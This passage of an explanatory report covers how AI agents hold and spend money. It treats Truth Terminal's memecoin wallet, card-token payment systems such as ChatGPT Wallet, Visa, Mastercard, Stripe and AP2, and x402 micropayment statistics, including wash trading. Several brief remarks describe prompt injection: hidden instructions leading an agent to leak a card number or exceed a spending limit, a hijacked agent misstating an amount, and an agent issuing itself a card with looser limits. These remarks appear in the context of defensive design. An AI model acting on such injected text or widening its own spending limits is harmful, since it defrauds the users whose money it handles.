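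In a real market, a seller can get a bit more than the formula predicts, because a popular token trades in several pools and exchanges, and bargain hunters may buy after the price falls. The seller can also get less, because every transfer is public, and traders who see a famous wallet selling can sell before it has finished.

A token's price is also easiest to manipulate when a few people own most of the supply. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had returned more than 100% and found an alarming concentration of ownership in 385 of them, or 54%. GOAT's ownership looked less concentrated, since its ten largest holders had only about 10% of the supply. But Truth Terminal's wallet held whatever tokens strangers sent it, which makes its apparent value easy to inflate. Someone can create a million tokens, send 100,000 of them to the wallet and have a friend buy one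 for $10. A tracker that uses the last trade price will then value the gift at $1 million.

### The $43 million wallet

The largest detailed figure for the wallet comes from Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, who put it at $43 million across more than 500 memecoins on about 23 January 2025. Her report gives enough numbers to break most of it down, with the price of GOAT from CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025):

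| Holding | Price per token | Paper value |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 BORI | about $278 | over $25 million |
| 5.1 million Fartcoin | $1.45 | $7.4 million |
| About 5 million GOAT | $0.32 | $1.6 million |
| All other tokens | | about $9 million |

(Vasileva's text has 5.1 billion Fartcoin, but the dollar value she gives only fits 5.1 million.)

More than half of the fortune was in a single token, BORI, which somebody had sent for free. Vasileva warned that the wallet couldn't easily sell the donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them. The Fartcoin was the easiest part to sell because its market was unusually active for a memecoin. The wallet could probably have raised some millions of dollars in a hurry, much less than $43 million.

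MDZ gives an even higher figure, saying the AI earned $66 million, which is probably another paper value. It also says the AI can't spend any of that money, but this is wrong, because Ayrey had already sold a large block of tokens.

### The January sale and the foundation

That sale took place around midday GMT on 21 January 2025. An anonymous buyer had offered to buy Fartcoin from the wallet, and Ayrey sold 15 million tokens over the counter, meaning directly rather than through a pool or an exchange. The buyer was supposed to hold them for the long term. A private deal like this avoids the price collapse in the table above, but a buyer of so many tokens will normally want a discount.

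Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, valued the sale at $25 million, or $1.67 a token. At $1.45 a token, the price Vasileva gives for two days later, it would be $21.8 million. Neither Vasileva nor CoinGape reports what the buyer paid. Fartcoin fell on the news, by 13% in a day according to Amaral and 16% according to CoinGape.

It's unclear where the money went. CoinGape reports that the proceeds went into more GOAT, but the wallet's entire GOAT holding was then worth only about $1.6 million. Either the sale raised far less than $25 million, or Ayrey had spent only a small part of the proceeds on GOAT by then. At about the same time, somebody swapped 902,374 Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and many traders suspected a link to Truth Terminal. The amounts are consistent with a link, since adding 3.07 million to the 1.93 million GOAT the wallet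 held in October makes 5 million, the 0.5% of the supply that Vasileva reports. This isn't proof, because the wallet may have received or sold other GOAT in between.

Ayrey announced the sale together with the legal entity he had promised in October, a foundation set up in early 2025 to hold the wallets and the intellectual property. It had a council of people to act for the AI. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution, comparable to a guardianship. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the eventual goal is to make Truth Terminal autonomous, and a financial committee discussed with Ayrey how to manage the tokens without disrupting the market. Pirate Wires says the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians.

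Tax was one reason for the change. According to Vasileva, lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. Someone in his position could owe tax on millions of dollars that he could never get by selling the tokens. The foundation moved this problem away from Ayrey, but people still made the decisions, and there were now several of them between the model and the money instead of only one.

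GOAT traded at 32 cents at the time of the announcement, about three quarters below its peak, even after rising 16% that day. Prices like these can halve in weeks, so the January 2025 figures are no guide to the wallet's value in late 2026.

### Did the money hire anyone?

Accounts of the episode mention only one payment to a named person, and it went to Ayrey. MDZ reports that the first use of Andreessen's bitcoin was to pay him $1,000 for access to an image-generation service, after which the account began posting strange pictures. It's hard to count this as hiring, because Ayrey was the operator, managed the wallet that paid him and would have had to set up the service anyway.

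The lawyers and the members of the council also worked for the project. Ayrey recruited them, and neither Vasileva nor Pirate Wires reports who paid them. He also told Pirate Wires that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma to talk with the model. Neither source mentions anyone doing physical work for the account, although some of its requests, such as planting forests, would have required it.

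Lack of money can't have been the reason. At $20 per errand, Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin alone would have paid for 2,500 errands, and bitcoin trades in such volume that selling that much barely moves the price. The model had no known way to book a worker or send a payment, but it could write posts, and by late October 2024 it had 113,000 followers. If it had offered $100 to whoever planted a tree and sent a photograph, people would probably have accepted within the hour, though Ayrey would have had to approve the post and make the payment.

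## How do agents pay with cards and through payment processors?

Truth Terminal's wallet held bitcoin and memecoins, which few shops accept. Nearly all online shops take cards, so companies that want agents to do people's shopping have mostly built on the card networks.

Payment companies give agents a card token, a substitute for the card number that works only for a specific agent, merchant or purchase. A thief who copies a token for one $80 order at one shop can do very little with it. Giving the agent the card number would be simpler, but that number works at almost any online shop until the card expires, and an email with hidden instructions could get the agent to reveal it.

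### One purchase from instruction to refund

OpenAI launched a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and is offering it first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. They can use it only through "dots", OpenAI's name for agents that carry out tasks for a user.

Suppose a user asks a dot to order a desk lamp for no more than $80. The purchase goes through these steps:

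1. The user adds a card, which is necessary only once.
2. The dot finds a lamp and fills a basket at the shop. The user then sees the merchant, the items, the total, the card and any shipping or recurring-payment terms.
3. The user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.
4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
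5. The dot uses the token at the shop's checkout, where a person would type in a card number.
6. The shop's payment processor, the firm that handles card payments for it, asks for authorisation. The network matches the token to the real card and passes the request to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it.
7. The shop sends the lamp, and the banks settle the charge.

The $80 limit in the user's message is only an instruction to the model. If the dot picks a $95 lamp, the user has to notice the total in step 3. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details, so a bad choice of lamp is about the worst that can result from an approved purchase.

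Card payments usually settle within one or two days of authorisation, according to *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe for businesses that give cards to agents. The final charge can differ from the authorised amount. In the guide's example, a merchant gets authorisation for $75 but charges $92, and the agent compares the two amounts and disputes the extra $17. With Stripe's cards, the business has 110 days after a charge clears to dispute it. A ChatGPT Wallet user keeps the card's usual protection and can ask the bank to reverse the charge if a purchase arrives broken, which someone who pays in USDC can't do because no bank is involved in the payment.

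A purchase can also fail even if the user has approved it and has enough credit. Many retailers block automated checkout because bots buy up scarce goods. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that these retailers now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests so that a website can verify where they come from. Fraud systems may still decline the payment or cancel the order.

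Some companies deliberately refuse to sell to agents, however much credit the agents have. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines announced, two days before the wallet's launch, that it would block them from booking tickets.

### How Mastercard and Visa identify agents

The networks had announced their own systems for agents a year and a half earlier. Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025. According to its announcement (Mastercard, 2025), agents must register and pass verification before they can pay on their users' behalf. Mastercard then issues "Agentic Tokens", each of which, according to Vorniceanu, is uniquely tied to one user. Both the bank and the merchant can recognise that an agent made the payment.

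Mastercard's examples cover consumers and businesses. In one, a woman planning her thirtieth birthday discusses outfits with an agent, which buys the ones she likes. In another, a small textile company's agent arranges an order from a foreign supplier and pays with a token for a virtual corporate card (a card number with no physical card).

Registration gives the network more control than a token alone. A bank can cancel one customer's card, but a network that can identify the agent behind each payment can presumably block that agent from every card at once. But a company that only wants its agent to buy things can avoid registration by giving it an ordinary virtual card to use at online checkouts. The shop then receives a normal card payment and may not know that software made it.

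Progress after the launch was fairly slow. The payments company PayOS completed what it called the first live transaction with an Agentic Token on 29 September 2025, five months after the announcement. Earlier that month, Mastercard (2025) had promised that all its US cardholders would be able to shop using agents before the holiday season.

Visa presented Intelligent Commerce one day after Mastercard's Agent Pay. The user enrols a card with a payment passkey, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. A passkey is a login credential that stays on the user's device, typically behind a face or fingerprint check. Visa replaces the card details with a token, which also confirms that the user's chosen agent may act for them.

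Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025) says that users can set spending limits and conditions, and that Visa receives information about the agent's purchases in real time so that it can enforce controls and help with disputes. Visa can therefore block a $300 charge even if hidden text on a web page causes the agent to ignore a $200 limit.

In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets approved agents identify themselves to merchants. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In 2026 Visa began a programme in which participants test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants. Visa says the programme is partly meant to find gaps before such payments become common, which suggests they weren't common yet.

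Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI on 10 June. Banks were already worried that customers might overspend, get the wrong item or deny having authorised a purchase, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT, letting AI agents shop*. Visa promised spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants. ChatGPT Wallet came out five months later with the approval step, but OpenAI had postponed preset spending limits.

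### Stripe's cards and PayPal's invoices

Stripe acted before either network, launching its agent toolkit on 14 November 2024. This software package lets developers connect an agent to Stripe's services, including one that creates virtual cards.

Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows* shows how an agent might use a virtual card. A user asks for a flight from New York to San Francisco for under $500. The agent finds one for $250 and another for $300. The user picks the $300 flight, and the program creates a virtual card with a total spending cap of $300. The program can cancel the card after the purchase. The user approves the payment by choosing the flight, so this is the second level of financial autonomy, but a developer could skip that step and let the agent spend up to the cap.

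Stripe called the toolkit an "early exploration" and recommended trying it in test mode first, because agents don't always behave the same way. An agent can also use the toolkit to collect money, by sending an invoice or posting a payment link.

PayPal's Agent Toolkit, launched on 14 April 2025, is closer to this second use. According to Vorniceanu, it manages orders, sends invoices and handles subscriptions. These tasks help a business collect money but give its agent little power to spend any. PayPal has reached shoppers mostly through partners. In May 2025 the AI search company Perplexity began letting US users pay with PayPal or Venmo for products, travel and tickets it found for them. In October PayPal agreed to build Mastercard's Agent Pay into its wallet.

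By 2026 Stripe was selling Issuing for agents, a full version of what its toolkit had outlined. It lets a business give each agent its own virtual card. Stripe's guide shows one card that can spend up to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, and another that works only at airlines and hotels. Businesses can change these limits at any time or freeze the card.

A business can also have its own software approve or decline each charge. By default, the software has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's standing rules. Hardly anyone could read a payment request and decide that quickly, so in practice software checks the agent's charges.

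Stripe lets businesses ask an agent to create new cards and cardholders through MCP. An agent with permission to do this could presumably issue itself a second card with looser limits, so an operator who relies on a card's limits should withhold that permission.

Stripe offers consumers a more cautious product, built on the same cards, through Link. This payment service for shoppers has more than 200 million customers. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that a user first gives an agent access to a Link wallet. The agent then submits a spending request with an explanation. The user must approve the request on the web or a phone before Link releases a one-time card or a token that it can restrict by amount, currency and merchant.

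OpenAI later described ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Link already hid card details from agents and required approval for each purchase, so OpenAI's main addition was the face or fingerprint check.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

An agent that shops on a website has to use pages designed for people. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published on 29 September 2025, instead gives merchants and agents a shared format for orders. OpenAI first used it for Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT.

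In OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user taps "Buy" and confirms the order, shipping and payment details. Stripe then creates a Shared Payment Token limited to one merchant and the order total. ChatGPT passes the token to the merchant with the order. The merchant decides whether to accept the order, charges the token, and handles delivery and returns as it would for any other sale. It also pays OpenAI a small fee.

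Instant Checkout was at the second level of financial autonomy because the user confirmed every step. It handled one item at a time, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants using the shop software Shopify would join soon. But Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from it and by March had introduced a redesigned feature for finding and comparing products.

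Having to sign up merchants probably held Instant Checkout back, because an agent that can buy from only a few shops isn't much use. ChatGPT Wallet largely avoids this problem, since its tokens work at shops' existing checkouts, but it has to get past those shops' bot defences.

### AP2 and its mandates

A token for $230 at a shoe shop proves that a payment of that amount is allowed there, but not which shoes the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched on 16 September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, is meant to provide that evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. As with a blockchain payment, changing the record after it is signed makes the signature invalid.

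Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide from a European payment processor, gives the example of a customer who wants the new "Apollo" sneakers from a shop called SneakerWorld. They go on sale next Tuesday, and the customer will pay anything under €250. With a price of €230 and a shoe size added, the original version of AP2 would produce these records:

| Mandate | What it records | When |
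|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | One pair of Apollo sneakers from SneakerWorld, on release, for less than €250 | The customer signs it in advance |
| Cart Mandate | One pair, size 42, for €230 | The agent creates it on Tuesday |
| Payment Mandate | €230 from the customer's card | The agent creates it on Tuesday |

The customer does not have to be present on Tuesday. Anyone who checks the records can see that the permission covers €230 but not €260.

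If the customer is present, they sign at the end. PayPal explains that the merchant signs the basket to guarantee it will supply the goods, and the customer signs to approve the basket. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the three mandates as a chain that accompanies the transaction.

The current AP2 specification has two kinds of mandate, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* adds that each has an open and a closed form. The open form sets conditions for a later purchase, roughly as the Intent Mandate does, and the closed form covers a particular basket.

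Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes what happens when the customer is present. The agent fills in the closed mandates and sends them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no AI model controls. Otherwise, a faulty or hijacked agent might show the customer €200 and get a signature for €230. After the customer signs, the firm that holds the card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential, such as a card token. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it offered, then takes the payment. Both sides get receipts they can use in a dispute.

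Worldline tells merchants that a mandate gives them "cryptographic certainty" that the agent has authority to act. The signature supports that claim, provided nobody has tricked the customer or stolen the key, but it can't show that the mandate's terms match what the customer meant. If the customer forgets to state a shoe size and the agent buys a 38, the purchase is within the mandate even if the shoes don't fit. More detailed mandates prevent more mistakes, but they take longer to write, which reduces the time the customer saves by using an agent.

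Agents became able to buy things while the customer is away later than much of the publicity implied. The roadmap for the first version of AP2 listed support for cards and for purchases with a person present. Google announced a version for "human not present" payments when it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of concert tickets, which an agent could buy the moment they go on sale.

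FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would use AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as starting points for common standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that writes the payment specifications, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another that works on how agents prove who they act for. A common standard seems likely because so many competitors are involved, though the work was only beginning at the time of the announcement.

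### Does any agent pay without asking?

These products differ in how much a person still has to do before an agent can pay:

| Product | What a person does | Level of financial autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal Agent Toolkit (April 2025) | Pays the orders and invoices that the agent prepares | 1 |
| Instant Checkout (September 2025) | Confirms the order, shipping and payment | 2 |
| Link's wallet for agents (2026) | Approves each spending request | 2, with 3 planned |
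| ChatGPT Wallet (November 2026) | Approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan | 2, with 3 planned |
| Stripe's agent toolkit (November 2024) | Picks a purchase or sets a cap, as the developer chooses | 2 or 3 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay (April 2025) | Decides what the agent may buy | 2 or 3 |
| AP2 (September 2025) | Signs for each purchase or, in the newer version, signs conditions in advance | 2 or 3 |
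| Visa Intelligent Commerce (April 2025) | Sets spending limits and conditions | 3, but 2 in ChatGPT Wallet |
| Stripe's Issuing for agents (2026) | Sets limits on the agent's card | 3 |

None of them reaches the fourth level, and no card product can, because the issuing bank can always refuse a charge. Stripe lets a business remove every limit from a trusted agent's card, but the business can still freeze the card.

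In late 2025, Forrester judged that agents did not yet pay without explicit human intervention. For consumers, this was still largely true a year later. ChatGPT Wallet and Link both require the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, with limits on the amount, category or time period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* confirms that the first release doesn't include this. It also reports that users can't add virtual cards at launch, so they can't set their own limit by adding a virtual card with a low cap.

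Businesses are in a different position because Stripe sells them cards that agents can use "to make purchases autonomously", with a person involved only in setting the rules. A person also sets up a standing order at a bank, and its payments are still automatic. Forrester might call setting the rules a human intervention, but by that standard no payment by an agent with an operator would count as autonomous.

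Forrester was therefore right about what shoppers could use, but it was wrong, at least by 2026, about what was possible. It was arguably too strict even in 2025, since Stripe's toolkit already had the necessary parts. It is harder to tell how many businesses let agents pay unsupervised, because Stripe's guide describes what customers can do but gives no usage figures.

### Paying a person by card

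Most of these systems can pay only a merchant. A Shared Payment Token names a merchant, and Mastercard's and Visa's announcements describe purchases from shops and suppliers, although both companies also run separate services that send money to people's debit cards. PayPal comes closest to letting agents pay individuals, because its ordinary users can send money to one another, but the tasks that Vorniceanu lists for its toolkit don't include that. The photographer in Nairobi could receive 25 USDC at an address she had just created, but to take a card payment she would first have to sign up with a payment processor or find a company to take it for her.

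In many countries, a person who works alone can become a merchant after an identity check. The worker could send the agent a payment link for $25, and the agent could pay it with a virtual card. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common US rate for online card payments, the processor would keep about $1.03. That is over 200 times the average network fee for a USDC transfer on Base, though it may be less than the worker would pay to convert USDC to local currency.

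Card payments also shift risk from the agent's operator to the worker. If the photograph shows the wrong shop, the operator can dispute the charge. But a dishonest operator can also dispute the charge weeks after receiving a good photograph, and the worker can't take the photograph back. With Stripe's 110-day limit on disputes, she could wait more than three months before being sure of her $25.

But an agent often doesn't need to pay the worker directly. In one example in Stripe's guide, a fulfilment agent uses its card to pay $75 to "Logistics Co", which has the category code for courier services. The courier company chooses and pays the driver, who may never learn that software placed the order. People also buy much of their physical work from businesses, including plumbing, cleaning and flower delivery.

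An agent with a company card can therefore already get people to do physical work if a business sells that work online and accepts the agent as a customer. It has more trouble with odd jobs that no business offers, such as photographing a particular shopfront the same afternoon. For those, it needs a worker who can take its money directly or a marketplace that accepts the card and pays the worker.

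## How do programs pay each other, and how much do they spend?

An agent checking a house for its user may need to buy one flood record from a company's database for 1 cent. It would normally need an account there, which, according to KPMG's *The next era of payments*, involves signing up, adding a payment method, buying credits in advance and storing an access key. x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, instead includes the payment in the request for the data.

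The name x402 comes from the status codes that web servers send with every reply, such as 404 for a missing page. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the 1997 version of the web's main protocol reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for paid content. The code went unused for more than twenty years because no payment system could handle the small sums involved. Coinbase developed x402 with Cloudflare. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now maintains it.

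### One payment with x402

The agent would buy the flood record in five steps:

1. The agent's program requests the record from the company's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: 0.01 USDC, the address to pay and the network to use.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer 0.01 USDC to that address within a stated period. The program repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
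4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments for sellers. The facilitator compares the amount and recipient with the server's terms, sends the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the gas.
5. The USDC contract checks the signature and moves the money, and the server sends the record.

Because the facilitator pays the gas, the agent needs only USDC, not ether. The signature protects the payment as it does an ordinary blockchain transfer, so the facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, or submit the payment twice. But a facilitator can refuse to submit a payment, and the market is concentrated. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced x402 payments on Base over 280 days and found that one facilitator handled nearly two thirds of them.

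Nobody in this exchange checks whether the data is any good, so a company can send an empty file and keep the cent. An agent that loses a cent can buy elsewhere next time, but a $500 purchase would have no more protection.

The exchange doesn't require an AI model either. Anyone can write a script that makes the same requests and leaves the same record on the blockchain, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs.

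### Why a card can't collect 1 cent

US card processors commonly charge sellers 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, so a seller would lose 29 cents on a 1-cent record and would have to charge about 31 cents to break even. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, says most payments by agents are smaller than the 30-cent fee.

Network fees are much lower. Ling and colleagues estimate that the gas for all 136.7 million payments they found on Base cost about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. A second estimate, with more samples from the busiest months, comes to about 0.1 cents. The table uses the higher figure:

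| Price | Card fee | Card fee relative to price | Gas on Base relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 30 cents | 300 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 cent | 30 cents | 30 times | 26% |
| $1 | 33 cents | 33% | 0.3% |
| $25 | $1.03 | 4% | 0.01% |

Even with x402, settling a payment of a tenth of a cent can cost more than the payment is worth, so such payments make sense only while somebody else pays the gas fee. The largest facilitator charged nothing until 1 January 2026, when it introduced a fee per payment. The number of daily payments on Base dropped by about 684,000 at that point. Some of the heaviest users stopped within days of the change, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

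Cards can handle small purchases if the agent prepays for many at once. The card fee on $10 of credit is 59 cents, or about 0.06 cents for each of 1,000 records. That's less than the gas, but the agent needs an account with the seller, and if it wanted only one record, it has paid for 999 it doesn't need. x402 is most useful to an agent that buys a little from many sellers and may never return to them.

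The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in mid-March 2026, lets agents pay in bulk without an account. According to Dune, a blockchain data company, an agent in an MPP "session" authorises a spending limit once and then makes many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each. With a $5 limit, an agent could buy 500 records at 1 cent each. Under x402, that would normally take 500 transactions and about $1.30 in gas fees. x402 also has a version that lets the facilitator charge any amount up to a signed maximum, but Ling and colleagues found that the 11 addresses offering it had earned at most $1,041.

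Visa describes MPP's design as two-party, so the buyer and seller don't need a facilitator between them. MPP also accepts more kinds of money than x402, which settles almost entirely in USDC. Visa contributed a specification for card payments, and the company Lightspark added Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. MPP's directory listed more than 100 services on the first day.

### What a signature should allow

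Anyone who gets hold of a signed authorisation can submit it, so its terms need to limit what the holder can do. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares what a buyer approves with everything the wallet's signature allows. It shows that a signature can stay within what the buyer approved only if it fixes the recipient, caps the total and expires when the permission ends.

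In their example, a buyer tells an agent to pay a coffee shop at most $25 in USDC by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit" that displays the shop's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date. These details look right, but the permit only gives the shop a right to withdraw 25 USDC, and Friday is the last day to register that right. Once registered, the right never expires, and whoever controls the shop's key can send the money to any address, so a thief who steals the key a month later can take the $25.

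The ordinary x402 authorisation avoids this problem because it names a recipient and an amount, has a start and end time, and works only once. But if a program wrongly treats a payment as failed and signs another, the seller may hold two valid authorisations for one purchase. The facilitator also checks the payment against the seller's terms, not the buyer's instructions, so if the seller asks for $250 instead of $25 and the wallet signs, the payment passes.

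The researchers generated 2,130 signed messages of many kinds and ran almost 63,000 test programs on them, mostly attempts to move money in ways the buyer hadn't approved. The tests succeeded on 1,680 of the messages. Of these, 265 had passed both a check of the displayed details and a check against a list of approved addresses. The researchers' own checker, which examines a message before the wallet signs it, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

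These numbers don't show how often real wallets sign unsafe messages, because the researchers made most of the messages faulty on purpose. The researchers also wrote the checker and most of the attacks, which makes a perfect score less surprising. An independent tool composed its own attacks on a sample, and none of them got past the checker, though the tool missed 7 of the 56 unsafe messages in that sample.

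### Fourteen cents or a fraction of a cent?

Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, counted 109.6 million x402 payments worth about $15.0 million from May 2025 to 21 April 2026. MPP settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks. The mean payments follow:

- x402: $15.0 million / 109.6 million = 14 cents
- MPP: $25,000 / 115,000 = 22 cents

Yet Visa also describes the average payment on both as "a fraction of a cent". That could be true of the median, the middle payment when they are sorted by size, but not of the mean. If 99 payments are half a cent each and one is $13.50, the median is half a cent and the mean is 14 cents.

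Other data show the same pattern. Bitquery, a blockchain data provider, gives a median of 0.6 cents for payments on Base that use x402's type of authorisation, and its totals imply a mean of $3.70, though its count includes some payments outside x402. FintecDaily reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis found 87% of x402 payments on Base were between 0.01 and 10 cents, with 1 to 10 cents the most common range. A typical x402 payment is therefore probably around a cent, which roughly fits Visa's phrase, although the mean does not. There is less evidence on MPP. One MPP transaction may cover many requests in a session, and the price per request would then be below 22 cents.

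Payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value of x402 payments by early 2026, up from about 49%, according to Chainalysis figures reported in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. The article dates the 49% figure to early 2025, but x402 didn't exist then, so the figure presumably refers to the months after its launch.

Chainalysis took the growing share of larger payments as a sign that people were using x402 for more than small experiments. But a large payment is evidence of this only if the buyer and seller are different parties.

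### What adjustment removes

Visa's totals are adjusted, which means they leave out payments that Artemis identified as tests or as wash activity, where someone pays themselves to make a service look busy. Most published totals are not adjusted:

| Source | Period and networks | Payments | Value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, adjusted | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
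| KPMG | To February 2026 | 161.3 million | $43.6 million | 27 cents |
| Keyrock, quoted by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base only, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Chainalysis, quoted by FintecDaily | All networks, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |

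KPMG's figures are about two months older than Visa's, but they include nearly 50% more payments and almost three times as much money. The unadjusted totals also differ, partly because x402 payments aren't labelled as such on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues counted only payments that used the right type of authorisation and came through a known facilitator. Without the facilitator condition, their total would have been $772 million. Subtracting one source's total from another's therefore doesn't measure growth.

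Inflating payment counts costs very little, and people have a reason to do it because public rankings list services by how many payments they complete. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to the address of a service called lnpay. Of the $415,765 that address received, all but less than $7,000 (98%) went back to the wallet that had funded the 337 wallets. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent, but neither case shows that many customers wanted to buy something.

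They traced the money behind every payment on Base and sorted the payments into three groups:

| What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21% | 54% |
| Payer and recipient belong to the same group of linked wallets, but some money leaves the group | 64% | 17% |
| The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15% | 29% |

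More than half of the value was therefore fictitious, which greatly weakens Chainalysis's inference from larger payments. The middle group is harder to judge, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account even when the transfers reflect real sales. If that group is counted as real, real spending was at most $20.3 million. It was at least $187,861, the amount that apparently independent payers sent to services the researchers could find in Coinbase's catalogue. Blockchain data can't narrow this range.

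Only 20.5 million of the payments on Base went to a recipient outside the payer's group. Even after adjustment, Visa's count of 109.6 million payments almost certainly includes tens of millions between linked wallets.

Hodge tried to estimate how much of the spending came from AI agents. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. His loose test counted payers as agents if their small payments varied in size. His strict test also required them to keep this up for months and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. He attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money to agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. That may be too low, because an agent that keeps buying one service at one price would look like a script. But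 even several times as much would be very little for a technology that companies present as the basis of a new economy.

### Later figures

Chainalysis counted 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). This running total can only rise, so it doesn't show how uneven the spending has been. Weekly spending peaked at just over $10 million in November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan, but was about $368,000 in the week of 17 August 2026. The mean payment that week was just under 4 cents.

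The adjusted figures rose slowly. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later total of $19 million from Visa and Artemis. Roughly 4,000 wallets made about 90% of that spending, or around $4,300 each. There are probably fewer customers than wallets, because one operator can run hundreds of them.

CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts adjusted use at 2.89 million payments a month in spring 2026 and attributes the low number to the need for users' approval. It suggests the number could reach 10 to 30 million if users set a budget and a list of approved sellers, then let agents make thousands of payments within those limits. The wallets already allow this, so the explanation depends on whether users trust agents enough to do it. A shortage of services worth buying could explain the low number just as well.

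### What the payments buy

Inference, or running an AI model to get an answer, is the largest category in Chainalysis's data. FintecDaily gives possible prices of 2 cents for a question and 8 cents for a piece of code. Data and search services are the next largest categories. For example, an agent might pay one program to search the web and another to summarise the results.

The mix of payments has changed a lot since the launch. Much of the early activity came from PING, a memecoin that people could get only by paying through x402. Hodge found that this kind of speculation dominated in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. Payments to AI services returned in mid-2026, through a router that passes agents' payments to different sellers.

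The number of listings greatly overstates the supply of services. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base but only 811 payment addresses. Two of those addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4. When Ling and colleagues sent a request to each of the 910 websites in the catalogue, only 474 replied with a demand for payment.

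Neither Hodge nor Chainalysis describes a category for human work. The data may still include some, since the blockchain doesn't record what a payment was for, and about $12.6 million on Base went to independent recipients that aren't in the catalogue. But a $20 errand costs more than 140 times Visa's mean payment, and 87% of the payments in Chainalysis's data were for 10 cents or less, so very few of the payments in that data can have been for errands.

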